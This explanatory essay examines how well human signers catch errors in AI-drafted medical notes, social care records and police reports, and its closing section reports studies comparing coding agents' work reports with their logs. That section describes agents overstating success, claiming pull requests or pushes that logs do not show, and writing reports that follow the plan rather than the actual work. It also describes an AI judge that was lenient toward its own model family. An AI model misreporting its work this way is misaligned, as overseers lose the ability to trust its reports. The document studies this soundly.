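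A Romanian survey hints that hospital staff who trust AI tools more check the output less. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a hospital in Timișoara, 56 of whom used AI at least weekly to write clinical documents. Most of these used ChatGPT, mainly for letters and discharge summaries. On average, they said they checked 70% of outputs line by line, and 64% had encountered an error that could have affected a patient. The correlation between trust and checking was −0.31.

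If trust grows over months without a visible mistake, checking will probably decline. The decline could sustain itself, since people who rarely check will find few reasons to check more. But each person took the survey only once and gave their own estimates, so it can't show that this happens.

### Experiments with known errors

To measure how many errors signers miss, researchers need to know where the errors are, so Biro and colleagues, who also audited two scribes, planted some in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary-care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore–Washington area received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained an error, either a factual inaccuracy or a potentially harmful omission.

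Of the 20 doctors, 13 to 15 missed each error in the AI-drafted replies, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). For each error, seven to nine doctors sent the draft unchanged, so at least four others edited it but left the error in. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

If omissions were far harder to catch than inaccuracies, the four errors would probably have differed more in how often doctors caught them. But four errors are too few to rule out a moderate difference. These doctors also had no visit to remember, so the result may not apply to a scribe's note, where the signer relies on memory of the visit to notice an omission.

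Doctors may also be more careful when the patient is real. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots, doctors used few of the AI-drafted replies and had to edit nearly all of those they used. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a comparison of AI replies with what doctors would write, based on 146,000 patient-doctor conversations. Shryock (2026) reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that the drafts often created more editing work than they saved. So doctors in real clinics do seem to change these drafts a lot, but this is only partly reassuring because many of the doctors in the simulation changed the drafts too.

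Signers did better at catching an error that an AI system made on its own. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Six physicians each produced a note from that draft. Five removed the false procedures, and the least experienced left them in.

The audit also found six omissions. When the same six physicians wrote notes on those cases by hand, 21 of the 36 notes left out the item the AI had omitted. The researchers took this to mean that the missing items were unimportant, and many may have been. But it could also mean that physicians and the AI tend to overlook the same things, which would make a physician a poor check on the AI's omissions.

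Experience also helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

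The radiologists had the image in front of them the whole time, so giving a signer the recording of a visit may do little good if she reads the draft first and finds it convincing. Rating a mammogram is different from proofreading a note, though, and few AI scribes would be wrong as often as the suggestions the radiologists saw.

### Whether writing the note is part of the thinking

Clinicians may do some of their thinking while writing the assessment and plan, the part of the note where they record what they believe is wrong and what they intend to do about it. If so, a clinician who signs an AI draft could miss some of that thinking even if she corrects every factual error. For example, a doctor who writes "a clot is unlikely because" has to give a reason, and will notice if she has none, but she could approve a finished version of that sentence in a draft without working out the reason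 herself.

Raka and colleagues warn that a fluent draft makes quick acceptance more likely. They also cite the generation effect, the finding that people learn information better when they produce it than when they only review it.

Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where’s Wally? & Nobody's Story*, add that a general practitioner who rereads her own note months later can pick up her earlier train of thought. Some clinicians report losing this ability. The University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* summarizes a review of 27 articles, in which clinicians described not recognizing their own notes or not remembering the patient at the next visit.

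Raka and colleagues also describe an error that fact-checking would miss. Every statement in a draft can be true, yet their order or emphasis can imply reasoning the clinician did not perform. To notice this, the signer has to compare the draft with her own reasoning, which is harder if she has never put that reasoning into words.

Supporters of AI scribes reply that a scribe frees the clinician to think during the visit, when thinking is most useful. A question that occurs to her while she writes notes in the evening often comes too late to ask. Leung (2025) says in *AI Scribes in Health Care* that studies consistently find that physicians feel more present with patients when using a scribe. Hassey and Gooch cite an English evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters, in which direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5% and appointments became 8.2% shorter. They accept those figures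 but doubt that the evaluation measured what matters.

Neither side has measured how AI-drafted notes affect clinical reasoning. More time with patients could improve diagnosis, but the evaluation measured time, not diagnostic accuracy. The generation effect concerns learning and memory, and the reports of clinicians forgetting patients are anecdotal. Leung also mentions an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which using a language model for a writing task impaired recall, but the task wasn't medical. Leung considers the effects on clinical reasoning unknown.

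Doctors can write a note themselves without thinking it through, as the emergency doctors' stock phrase "all other systems negative" showed. When AI drafts the note, the loss of thinking is probably small for a routine ear infection and larger for a puzzling case, where the doctor may not know what she thinks until she tries to write it down.

Trainee doctors face the greatest risk from AI scribes because they are still learning clinical reasoning, and they also save the most time. In one study of 8,581 clinicians that Raka and colleagues cite, scribe users saved an average of 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled time, while trainees saved 94. No study has measured whether trainees catch the errors in their drafts or still develop the reasoning skills that writing notes once taught. Raka and colleagues propose testing this with simulated visits, planted errors and occasional notes written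 without AI.

Hassey and Gooch also worry that clinicians will perform for the machine by saying aloud thoughts they once kept to themselves. This could help a later reviewer. If a doctor tells the patient "I don't think this is a clot, because your leg isn't swollen", the recording is evidence that she considered a clot, whoever writes the note.

### Social workers' case records

Social workers use similar tools, and they often set out their analysis in their records. In an assessment of a family's needs, the worker explains what they concluded and why, and other people then use the assessment to make decisions. Ferguson and Leedham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, describe writing and recording as core parts of social work practice, although people often call them a burden.

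The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI affects society, examined AI transcription tools in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The study ran from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), a British social care advice organization. The researchers carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who used the tools, and also spoke to managers and technical experts. Oliver Bruff, one of the Institute's researchers, presented the results in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

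Most of the social workers were enthusiastic. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and some could finish work at five o'clock for the first time in years. Employers and vendors made the social worker responsible for checking the drafts, but there was little agreement about what checking involved. Some workers read a draft for two minutes, looked for glaring errors and pasted it into the council's system. Others went through it line by line and saved no time.

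The workers had caught some serious errors. One draft listed a person as having symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had discussed. Other drafts gave space to the weather or the family's pets when the worker needed the record to focus on parents whose arguments were distressing a child. Raka and colleagues describe this problem of emphasis, and a worker checking only for false statements could easily miss it.

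None of the people Bruff's team interviewed thought errors were getting into their own records, but some said they were seeing possible AI errors in their colleagues' records. Both accounts could be true, since people who agree to an interview may be unusually careful. But a worker can't report an error she failed to notice, so her confidence in her own records is weak evidence that they are accurate.

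A worker who reads one record at a time has little chance of noticing some problems. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, Parker (2026), one of the Institute's directors, gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which someone who compared hundreds of records might see. Parker also acknowledges that the tools, used responsibly, may produce records at least as good as an overstretched social worker's own notes.

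Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, Scotland, defended the tools at the same webinar. In a pilot there, staff saved up to nine hours a week on average, and Morgan believes case records have become more detailed and accurate. Every worker must edit the draft and take ownership of it. Morgan compares the tool to "a Dictaphone and a typist". The comparison fits the transcript but not the summary, because a typist doesn't choose which parts of a conversation to keep.

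Morgan also wants managers to check that records are personal to each family and don't look as though AI produced them. This may encourage workers to rewrite generic text, which would be good for families. But it could also remove clues that would help a court recognize an AI draft. Bruff wants decision makers to be able to identify AI use more easily.

Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, described an experiment on how much a human check matters to the public. English carers read one of three descriptions of a social care assessment, in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked its summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Carers gave lower ratings on almost every measure when the scenario didn't mention a check. Those who read that the social worker had checked the summary rated the process as more transparent than handwritten notes,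 but worse for privacy.

According to Meers, the scenario said only that a social worker had checked the summary. The carers trusted this check a lot, even though it takes two minutes in some offices and hours in others.

### What patients notice

The poll in Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) had a similar result. YouGov surveyed 4,039 adults in April 2026, and 69% said they would be more comfortable with AI scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content.

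Healthwatch England also collected 44 accounts from people who chose to respond. Several patients had found errors that a professional had missed. One, who worked in healthcare, noticed a misdiagnosis in a summary and was told it was a typo. Another said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. The accounts can't show how often signers miss errors, and Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make records more or less accurate.

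Patients make useful reviewers because they were at the visit and didn't write the record, but they catch some kinds of errors better than others. Stanciuc describes a patient whose record said that a doctor had told them to continue taking Prozac, though the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. The patient could easily spot that error. In another case, a scribe dropped the first word of the test result "null demyelination", and the patient was told they had nerve damage. A patient who hasn't seen the original result can't correct a mistake like that.

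To check a scribe's note, patients also need to know that a scribe was used. Of the 2,795 people in the poll who had had an appointment in the past year, nearly 90% said they weren't aware of one being used, though many of their appointments may not have involved one.

Scribes may also cause omissions that nobody can find by comparing the note with the recording. If a patient decides not to mention abuse because a scribe is recording, the note and the recording will still match. In the poll, 48% of people were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 23% were when discussing domestic abuse. The poll measured comfort, so it doesn't show how often patients withhold information for this reason.

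### What a signature tells a later reviewer

A later reviewer can learn from a signature who is answerable for the record and that this person had a chance to correct it, but not how carefully they read it. The research so far allows only a very rough estimate of how many errors remain in signed notes.

In the Davis pilot, 5.3% of the rated drafts contained a serious error. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 notes would contain one. If signers missed these errors as often as Biro's doctors missed errors in patient messages, 260 to 300 signed notes would still contain one, or roughly one in 27. If they did as well as the emergency physicians who removed the imaginary splint, about 67 would, or one in 112. Neither study tested doctors signing notes of their own visits, so the true figure could be outside this range.

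The signature is weakest as evidence about what a note leaves out. If a signed note doesn't mention chest pain, the patient may not have had any, or the scribe may have left it out without the doctor noticing. Bruff asks how much weight a court should give an AI-drafted care record compared with one a person wrote. For omissions, the answer may depend on whether the recording still exists.

When a note is used as evidence of the signer's reasoning, it matters which sentences she wrote. If a doctor adds "clot unlikely, no leg swelling" to a draft, that is fairly good evidence that she thought about a clot, at least by the time she signed. If the AI scribe wrote the sentence and she left it in, she may have agreed with it or never read it. A reviewer with the first draft could see which sentences she added, but would still not know whether she had read the ones she left unchanged.

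## Police reports drafted by AI

Prosecutors use a police officer's report of an incident to decide whether to file charges, and judges use it to decide whether to hold someone before trial. The California Legislature's *SB 524* includes an argument from an association of public defenders that prosecutors rely on these reports almost entirely and do no investigation of their own. Public defenders have a reason to put this strongly, but the law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson, in *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate the emerging practice*, makes a similar point about minor offenses, where the report may be the basis for the charge, the plea bargain and the sentence. More than 95% of US criminal cases rely on plea bargaining, so there may never be a hearing at which anyone compares the report with what happened.

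A police report has to include some things that no recording captures, especially when the officer used force. Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, explains that courts judge force by a standard called objective reasonableness, which despite its name relies heavily on the specific officer's perspective. Suppose an officer knocks a man down because she believes he is reaching for a knife, and he turns out to have a phone. Her body camera may show his arm moving, but it can't show whether she thought she saw a knife or only decided afterwards that she had. Her report is the main evidence of what she thought, so if software supplies the sentence about the knife, the report contains reasoning she didn't do, on the point a court most needs to hear from her.

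### From body camera to signed report

The most popular tool for drafting police reports is Draft One, made by Axon (formerly Taser), the largest supplier of body cameras to US police. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the camera's audio uploads automatically when the officer stops recording, and software transcribes it. About five minutes later she can ask for a draft. She picks the recordings to use, enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether she made an arrest, and chooses a length between about 200 and 800 words. The software then suggests details to add, based on the transcript, and she can type or dictate notes in reply. A language model turns all this into a narrative, by default in the first person.

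Where the audio lacks something the report needs, the draft has a bracketed placeholder, which the officer must deal with before she can submit the report. She edits the draft with the transcript beside it, then types her name under a statement that she has reviewed the report in detail, believes it accurately represents her recollection, and is willing to testify to its accuracy. Finally, she pastes the text into her department's record system, or submits it directly if the department uses Axon's.

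The model drafts the report from the words spoken, without using the video. Like a medical scribe, it misses whatever nobody says aloud, so Axon advises officers to narrate what they observe and decide, and to repeat back what people tell them. This narration also leaves evidence of the officer's reasoning. But if an officer shouts "he's reaching" while the man's hands are still, the draft may state that he reached. The video is therefore a more independent check on the draft than the audio.

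Axon's *Draft One Product Card* promises that "creativity is turned off to prevent speculation or embellishment". This presumably means Axon has reduced the randomness in the model's word choice. That makes the output more repeatable, but the most likely wording can still be wrong. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, gives the example of a person who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening. The accuracy of the report then depends on whether the model interprets any "yeah" as an admission. In a medical case described to California legislators, an AI system recorded an HIV-positive patient as an intravenous drug user because the patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard.

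The best-known error so far was harmless. In Heber City, Utah, a body camera picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and Draft One produced a report in which the officer turned into a frog. *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (SmarterArticles, 2026) points out that nobody would approve that report. A draft saying that a suspect reached "into" his waistband, when he had reached "toward" it, would be far more dangerous because nothing in it would look wrong.

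Axon offers departments several settings meant to make officers read their drafts. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that an international spy network consisted of trained squirrels, and the officer can't copy or submit the text until she removes them. This shows that she looked through the draft, but an officer who skims for absurd sentences could easily miss a wrong preposition. Another setting requires her to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words. By a similar measure, even the lowest threshold would have stopped at least half of the physicians' notes in the Davis pilot. The setting also counts text that replaces a placeholder and words that the officer merely moves, so she could meet the 10% threshold in a 400-word draft by moving one 40-word passage.

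By default, Draft One can't be used for reports about felonies or incidents that ended in an arrest, though a department can turn this restriction off. The restriction limits the damage from any one error, but it leaves the tool available for minor cases, which are the least likely to go to trial. An officer could also get around the restriction by entering a less serious charge, though anyone who checked Axon's log would see this.

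The guide contains two smaller gaps. An officer can copy up to half the draft out of Axon's evidence system, 250 characters at a time, before she has to sign the statement. The default permissions for any new category of user that a department creates also let those users read transcripts but not watch the videos, so a department that didn't notice could have officers drafting reports from recordings they can't view.

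### The draft that disappeared

In July 2025 EFF published an investigation of Draft One based on public records from police departments and on Axon's manuals. It found that Axon did not keep the first draft. An officer who pasted the text into another company's record system and closed the window lost the draft, and no log recorded which words she had written. If a report contained a false statement, nobody could tell whether it came from the officer or from the model.

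EFF also found a recording of a product discussion in which an Axon manager said that drafts are not saved "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Lawyers could demand the drafts if they were saved.

Axon has also given more respectable reasons for not keeping drafts. According to Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, Axon told reporters that Draft One follows the long-standing police practice of keeping only the final, approved report. At the product discussion, another Axon employee compared the tool to a word processor, since officers don't have to save every version as they type. The user guide says Axon avoided storing drafts to keep police reports from being stored outside the department's own record system.

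The word-processor comparison is partly fair, since departments have never kept the sentences that officers deleted, and some of those would have been revealing. EFF replies that a word-processor draft has one author while a Draft One report has two, which seems the stronger argument. When an officer deletes a sentence from a report she wrote herself, the rest is still hers, so readers know whose account it is. Readers of a Draft One report can't know that without seeing the first draft.

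Some departments could not identify which reports the tool had drafted. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure at the end of each report drafted with the tool, so it could search for the words "Draft One". It found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. When a department in Colorado struggled with a similar request, Axon said that it tracked the reports internally and exported the list itself.

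Axon was also studying what officers changed. Axon's *FAQ* (2025), dated about two weeks before the investigation came out, describes a program in which a language model compares drafts with submitted reports from participating departments. The company keeps summaries of the edits, stripped of personal information, for up to seven years. These summaries might show how often officers correct the model's mistakes, which would help Axon improve the product, but they would be little use to a defendant who wanted to know whether the officer or the model wrote a particular sentence.

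The product has since changed. According to the user guide, a feature dated December 2025 lets US departments keep the first draft, and a department can now run a report on all its officers' use of the tool. Draft retention is off by default, which Axon says gives departments time to update their policies. It saves only the unedited draft.

### One sentence and some pictures

Draft One at least starts from a transcript of the event. In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, wrote that body-camera video showed an agent asking ChatGPT to compile a narrative for a report from only a brief description and several images. In the same footnote, part of an opinion about the conduct of immigration agents, she said that using ChatGPT for use-of-force reports undermined the agents' credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports", according to Lauer.

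A model asked to write several paragraphs from one sentence has to fill in the missing details, and it will tend to use what such reports usually contain. Ferguson told Lauer that the result reflects what the model thinks should have happened. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, called this use of AI close to the worst case. A court needs to know what that officer was thinking during the event, and a model that wasn't given that information can only make it up.

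Ellis noted differences between the official accounts and the video, but her footnote doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused them. She had seen ChatGPT used this way in at least one video, and officers can write inaccurate reports without it. She could check the reports against footage that neither the agent nor ChatGPT had composed. Without that footage, a judge could have read the reports and found nothing obviously wrong.

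Axon and similar companies mostly limit their tools to audio because, they say, models that interpret images are not yet effective enough for this work. One model may describe a facial expression as "aggressive" and another may describe it as "frightened", a difference that matters a great deal in a report about force.

### Speed, and what nobody measured

Axon says Draft One halves the time officers spend writing reports, and its chief executive has suggested it could free up a quarter of an officer's time. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 524* (2025) describes what was then the only randomized trial, in which Adams and colleagues found no measurable difference in how long officers took to write a report. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, decided not to keep Draft One after trying it for three months, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department*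 (2025). Other departments say it saves a lot of time, and EFF found that results varied even within a department.

The committee suggests that checking an AI draft takes up the time the draft saves. If so, a department that reports large savings has reason to find out whether its officers are checking their drafts. Long reports and good audio could also explain the savings, but the social workers who checked their drafts line by line saved no time either.

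The trial measured time, so it doesn't show whether the reports were accurate. According to KQED's *New State Law Requires Additional Safeguards When Police Use Generative AI*, some departments say AI-drafted reports are sometimes better than those officers write alone. That may be true, especially for officers who write badly, but it is easier to tell whether a report is well organized than whether it is accurate. Police reports still need the kind of count that Fox and colleagues made for medical notes.

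A department that kept its first drafts and footage could measure how often its reports contain serious errors fairly cheaply. If Palm Beach checked a random 300 of its 3,000 reports and found a serious error in 15, it could estimate the rate at 5%, give or take about two and a half percentage points. Comparing the first drafts with the final reports would also show how many of the model's errors the officers had caught. The auditors would need to watch the video as well as read the transcript, or they would miss any mistakes the transcription software had made.

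### What California requires

California's SB 524, which took effect on January 1, 2026, is the first US state law to require police to keep the first draft of a report written with AI. The table below follows the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 524*.

| Subject | Requirement | What the law leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The report must name every AI program used and state that AI wrote it "either fully or in part" | Which parts AI wrote |
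| Signature | The officer must verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct | How carefully the officer read it |
| First draft | The agency must keep it for as long as it keeps the official report | Later drafts, and notes the officer gave the AI |
| Officer's statement | Only the official report counts as the officer's statement | What else a lawyer may do with the draft |
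| Audit trail | The agency must keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it used, for as long as it keeps the report | How long the agency must keep the footage |
| Vendors | A vendor may use the data only for the agency's purposes or under a court order, but may access it to fix problems, reduce bias and improve the system | How far "system refinement" extends |

The enacted text allows the disclosure to appear either on each page or within the body of the report, so a reader who receives only a few pages of a long report might not see it. News reports, however, describe the disclosure as appearing on every page.

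The rule about the officer's statement protects officers from the model's mistakes. Suppose the draft describes a suspect stepping forward and the officer corrects this to stepping back. A lawyer can't treat the draft as the officer's earlier, contradictory account, because she never gave that account. The provision doesn't stop the lawyer from asking why she made the change, and she may simply answer that she watched the video.

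An earlier version of the bill, described by LegiPlex, would have required agencies to keep every draft. A police officers' association told KQED that this would have burdened short-staffed departments and created broad liability, and legislators narrowed the rule to the first draft. Agencies therefore keep the most useful draft, since a reviewer can compare it with the signed report to see the total effect of the editing. The comparison doesn't show whether the officer or a supervisor made a change, or whether someone altered a sentence twice.

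The law is also narrower than its title suggests. It applies to AI that drafts a narrative from body-camera or vehicle-camera recordings or from an officer's dictated report, and AW Attorneys' *SB 524* notes that it doesn't cover other uses of AI. An officer who typed one sentence into ChatGPT and attached some photographs would arguably not have to disclose using AI. The agent in Ellis's footnote was a federal employee, so the law, which covers state and local agencies, would not have applied to him in any case. But California's strictest rules still leave out drafts that aren't based on a recording.

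Utah passed SB 180 earlier in 2025. According to EFF, it requires a disclaimer on reports containing AI-generated text and requires officers to certify that they checked the reports for accuracy. These rules resemble the first two rows of the table. Under them, readers know to be careful, but they can't tell which sentences need scrutiny without the first draft.

More is known about how California agencies planned to comply than about what they have done since January. In October 2025, Fresno's police told KQED that Draft One already produced the required audit trail, and that they were working with Axon on storing the first draft and putting the disclosure on every page. An agency using Axon's new feature still has to set it up correctly. One setting deletes drafts when the retention period for their recordings ends. If an agency keeps its reports longer than its recordings, using that setting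 would break the law, and Axon tells such agencies to leave it off. Redacting a narrative when partly sealing a case also deletes its original drafts, unless someone downloads them first.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. California exempts police reports from public disclosure, according to an EFF guide for people requesting such records, so a researcher can't collect a thousand reports and look for patterns, though a defense lawyer may find out in a particular case whether the first draft exists. San Diego's police avoided the issue for a while by prohibiting AI-written reports, but in July 2026 they asked companies for information about such tools, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million, according to *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (McWhinney, 2026).

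At the end of 2025, EFF expected many more states to follow Utah and California. In states without a law, prosecutors can set the rules, because they decide which reports to accept. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, refuses any narrative written with AI's help, though it hopes to rely on such reports in the near future. Jones (2026) reports in *Michigan officers turn to AI for police reports* that a small but growing number of Michigan departments use AI, and that the Wayne County prosecutor has urged caution.

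### What a first draft can show

Comparing the first draft with the signed report is simple, and for each statement there are four possible results.

| In the first draft? | In the signed report? | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Someone added it, probably the officer |
| Yes | No | Someone noticed it and took it out |
| Yes | Yes | The model wrote it, and the officer accepted it or missed it |
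| No | No | Nothing; only the recording or a witness could reveal an omission |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the officer did some work. If the model wrote that a suspect "made a threatening gesture" and the officer replaced this with "raised his left hand", she evidently read the sentence and thought about it. In the third row, a reviewer can at least search the recording for the gesture. EFF worries that an officer whose testimony contradicts her report could blame the AI, but that excuse fails if the disputed sentence isn't in the first draft.

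If the sentence is in the first draft, the excuse may still be false. Draft One works the officer's typed and dictated notes into the draft, but Axon doesn't store those notes, and the log shows only that the officer provided some. An officer could type that the suspect threatened her, receive a draft that includes the threat, and later truthfully tell a court that the sentence was in the AI's version. The law's definition of a first draft, a document "produced solely by artificial intelligence", doesn't fit this case well. The problem is worse when the department allows officers to generate a draft without a recording, because the whole account then comes from notes that nobody keeps.

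First drafts could also help uncover slanted drafting by a vendor. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Jay Stanley (2026) argues that companies selling AI drafting tools often sell other police technology too, and have an interest in how reports describe it. He doesn't allege that any company has slanted its drafts. An auditor could test for this by checking how often first drafts mention the vendor's equipment when footage shows an officer using it. The auditor would need the footage because the most likely distortion is an omission, which the drafts alone wouldn't reveal.

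Reading an AI draft may change what an officer remembers. In experiments going back to the 1970s, Elizabeth Loftus and other psychologists found that people who receive misleading details about an event they watched sometimes later remember seeing those details. An officer who reads "the suspect clenched his fists" may likewise come to remember it, even if it didn't happen. She would then honestly testify to it and sign a statement that the report matches her recollection, though that recollection may come partly from the draft. Comparing the draft with the final report would show only that she left the sentence unchanged. Draft One's suggestions for extra details could have a similar effect before she reads any draft, if one of them assumes something that didn't happen.

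Watching the video or talking to a colleague can also change an officer's memory, so AI drafting didn't create this problem. The remedy is much the same in each case. The officer could record a short account of what she saw, thought and did before she sees the video, the suggestions or the draft, and the department could keep it with the report. Draft One already has a box for dictating notes, so the main change would be to ask for her account first and save it. This would take a few minutes of the time the tool is supposed to save, which is probably too much to ask for every report of a stolen bicycle. It seems worth the time for a report on the use of force, because a court could then compare her own account with everything written afterwards.

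## Coding agents' reports compared with their logs

A coding agent's report is much easier to check than a police report, because the agent's execution log is text that a program can search. To count the errors in police reports, an auditor would have to watch hours of video. Researchers have now compared thousands of coding agents' reports with what the agents did.

### Three records of one session

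A coding session can leave three records. The agent often writes a plan first, in prose or as a task list, and writes a report for the developer when it finishes. The third record is the execution log, which the agent doesn't write.

Suppose the agent in the online shop plans to read the tax file, correct the rounding and run the tests. It later reports that all the tests pass. If the log contains no command that runs tests, the claim is unfaithful, because the agent can act only through the software and any test run would appear in the log. A reviewer can establish this without knowing anything about sales tax. Medicine rarely allows such a clear check, because a doctor can examine a patient without saying so.

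Much of the research uses one public collection of real sessions, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). A free tool from the company Entire.io lets developers record their sessions and store them beside their code. The researchers gather these recordings from public repositories, which hold projects' code and its history. Each recording contains the developer's prompts, the agent's replies and its tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a command. The collection had about 6,000 sessions and 355,000 tool calls at its first release in April 2026, and almost 18,000 sessions and 2 million tool calls by September.

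The developers are volunteers working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions in the September release come from Entire.io's own repository. If a developer keeps none of the agent's work, the session never enters the collection, so some of the worst failures are probably missing. The developers seem fairly attentive, since they interrupted or objected about half the time in sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

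### How much of the work reaches the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the first release, which had 5,851 sessions. A language model split each final report into separate claims, and the researchers matched the claims to actions in the log. They measured omission as the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − *m*/*n*

Here *n* is the number of actions in the log, and *m* is the number of those that at least one claim refers to. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match at most one action, so a report with four claims about a 59-action session can cover at most 7% of the actions and must omit at least 93%. Across all sessions, reports referred to 9.4% of actions on average, which is higher than 7% partly because a few claims can cover a large share of a short log.

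The omission figure is less worrying than it sounds because it mostly reflects how short the reports are. A developer doesn't want to read about each of the 30 files the agent opened while looking for a bug. The matching rule also undercounts the actions a report covers, since it counts a claim like "I updated the imports in all twenty files" as covering one action.

The researchers also tested how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the kinds of action it implied, such as reading, writing or running something. The researchers scored each list against the log using F1, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The average was 0.20, so they concluded that a reader recovers about a fifth of the log.

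But this score depends on length too. If the model lists four actions and gets all four right, its score against a log of 59 actions is 2 × 4/(4 + 59), or 0.13. The median score was 0.14, so the typical report scored about the same as one with four claims, all accurate.

A sparse report is only a weak sign that a session went wrong. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, after adjusting for factors such as session length. A developer who checked only the sparsest reports would miss most of the sessions that went wrong.

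### Reports that lean toward the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether a report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, then calculated how much of the report's sequence appears, in the same order, in the plan. From this they subtracted how much of it appears in the log.

Suppose the shop's agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, reads again and stops, but reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. The report scores 1 against the plan, which includes both reported steps, and 0.5 against the log, which includes only the edit. The difference is +0.5, so the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

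In the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median difference was zero, and 38.7% of reports were closer to the plan than to the work. The difference tended to be larger in sessions where the agent departed further from its plan (rank correlation 0.55). In the sessions with the largest departures, the typical report resembled the plan more than the work.

Part of this trend comes from how drift is calculated. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, any part of the report that matches the plan must also match the log, so the difference can't be positive and the session can't show drift, however the agent wrote its report. A log with little variety would also tend to look like a departure from the plan and a poor match for the report, whatever the agent wrote. The researchers adjusted for the length of each record, which barely changed the trend and doesn't remove either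 problem. The drift is probably real, but weaker than the correlation makes it look.

Researchers don't know why an agent's report can match its plan even when the work went another way. Models may learn in training to tell a coherent story, or may use the plan as an outline when they summarize. A simpler possibility is that the agent organizes both the plan and the report around the developer's request, so the two resemble each other. In any of these cases, a developer who approved the plan and then reads a matching report has little reason to suspect that the agent did something else.

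### An AI judge that was too generous

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims but discarded the result. Simple rules, such as searching the log for a file name, could settle about 45% of the claims. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged most of the others. To check the model, the researchers judged 99 of the same claims by hand without seeing its verdicts.

The model found support in the log for 66 of the 99 claims, and the hand check found support for 36. The two agreed on 55 claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. In 37 of the 44 disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the hand check rejected.

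One of the rejected claims was "Created PR #117". A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to merge a change into a project. The log contained commands for looking at an earlier test run but none that created a pull request. In another session, the agent reported pushing its changes to the shared repository, but the log ended with a command that only displays the state of the files.

The judge model counted 35.3% of all claims as unsupported. The researchers conclude from this figure only that the true share is probably higher. The judge also came from the same model family as most of the agents whose reports it judged, which may have made it more lenient.

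### What unfaithful claims are about

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) relied on people to judge agents' claims. To identify the kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, they started with cases in SWE-chat where a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted it was wrong or unsupported. They could classify 339 such claims into 11 types across four categories. Some claims fit more than one category, so the categories' shares add up to more than 100%.

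| Category | Share of claims | What one agent reported | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | A new default limit would let the user see all serious findings | The page still requested only 100 at a time |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Pending to-do items had gone from 6 to 14 | There were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | One audio component was causing the silence | Nobody had isolated the cause |
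| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | A fix was already in a pull request | The pull request had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Agents seldom reported work they had not done. In one case, an agent asked to update an existing pull request merged the changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request took its code from a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had pushed to a new branch in the main repository. The developer noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent made another unsuccessful push before it found the mistake, sent the work to the right place and confirmed that the pull request could be merged.

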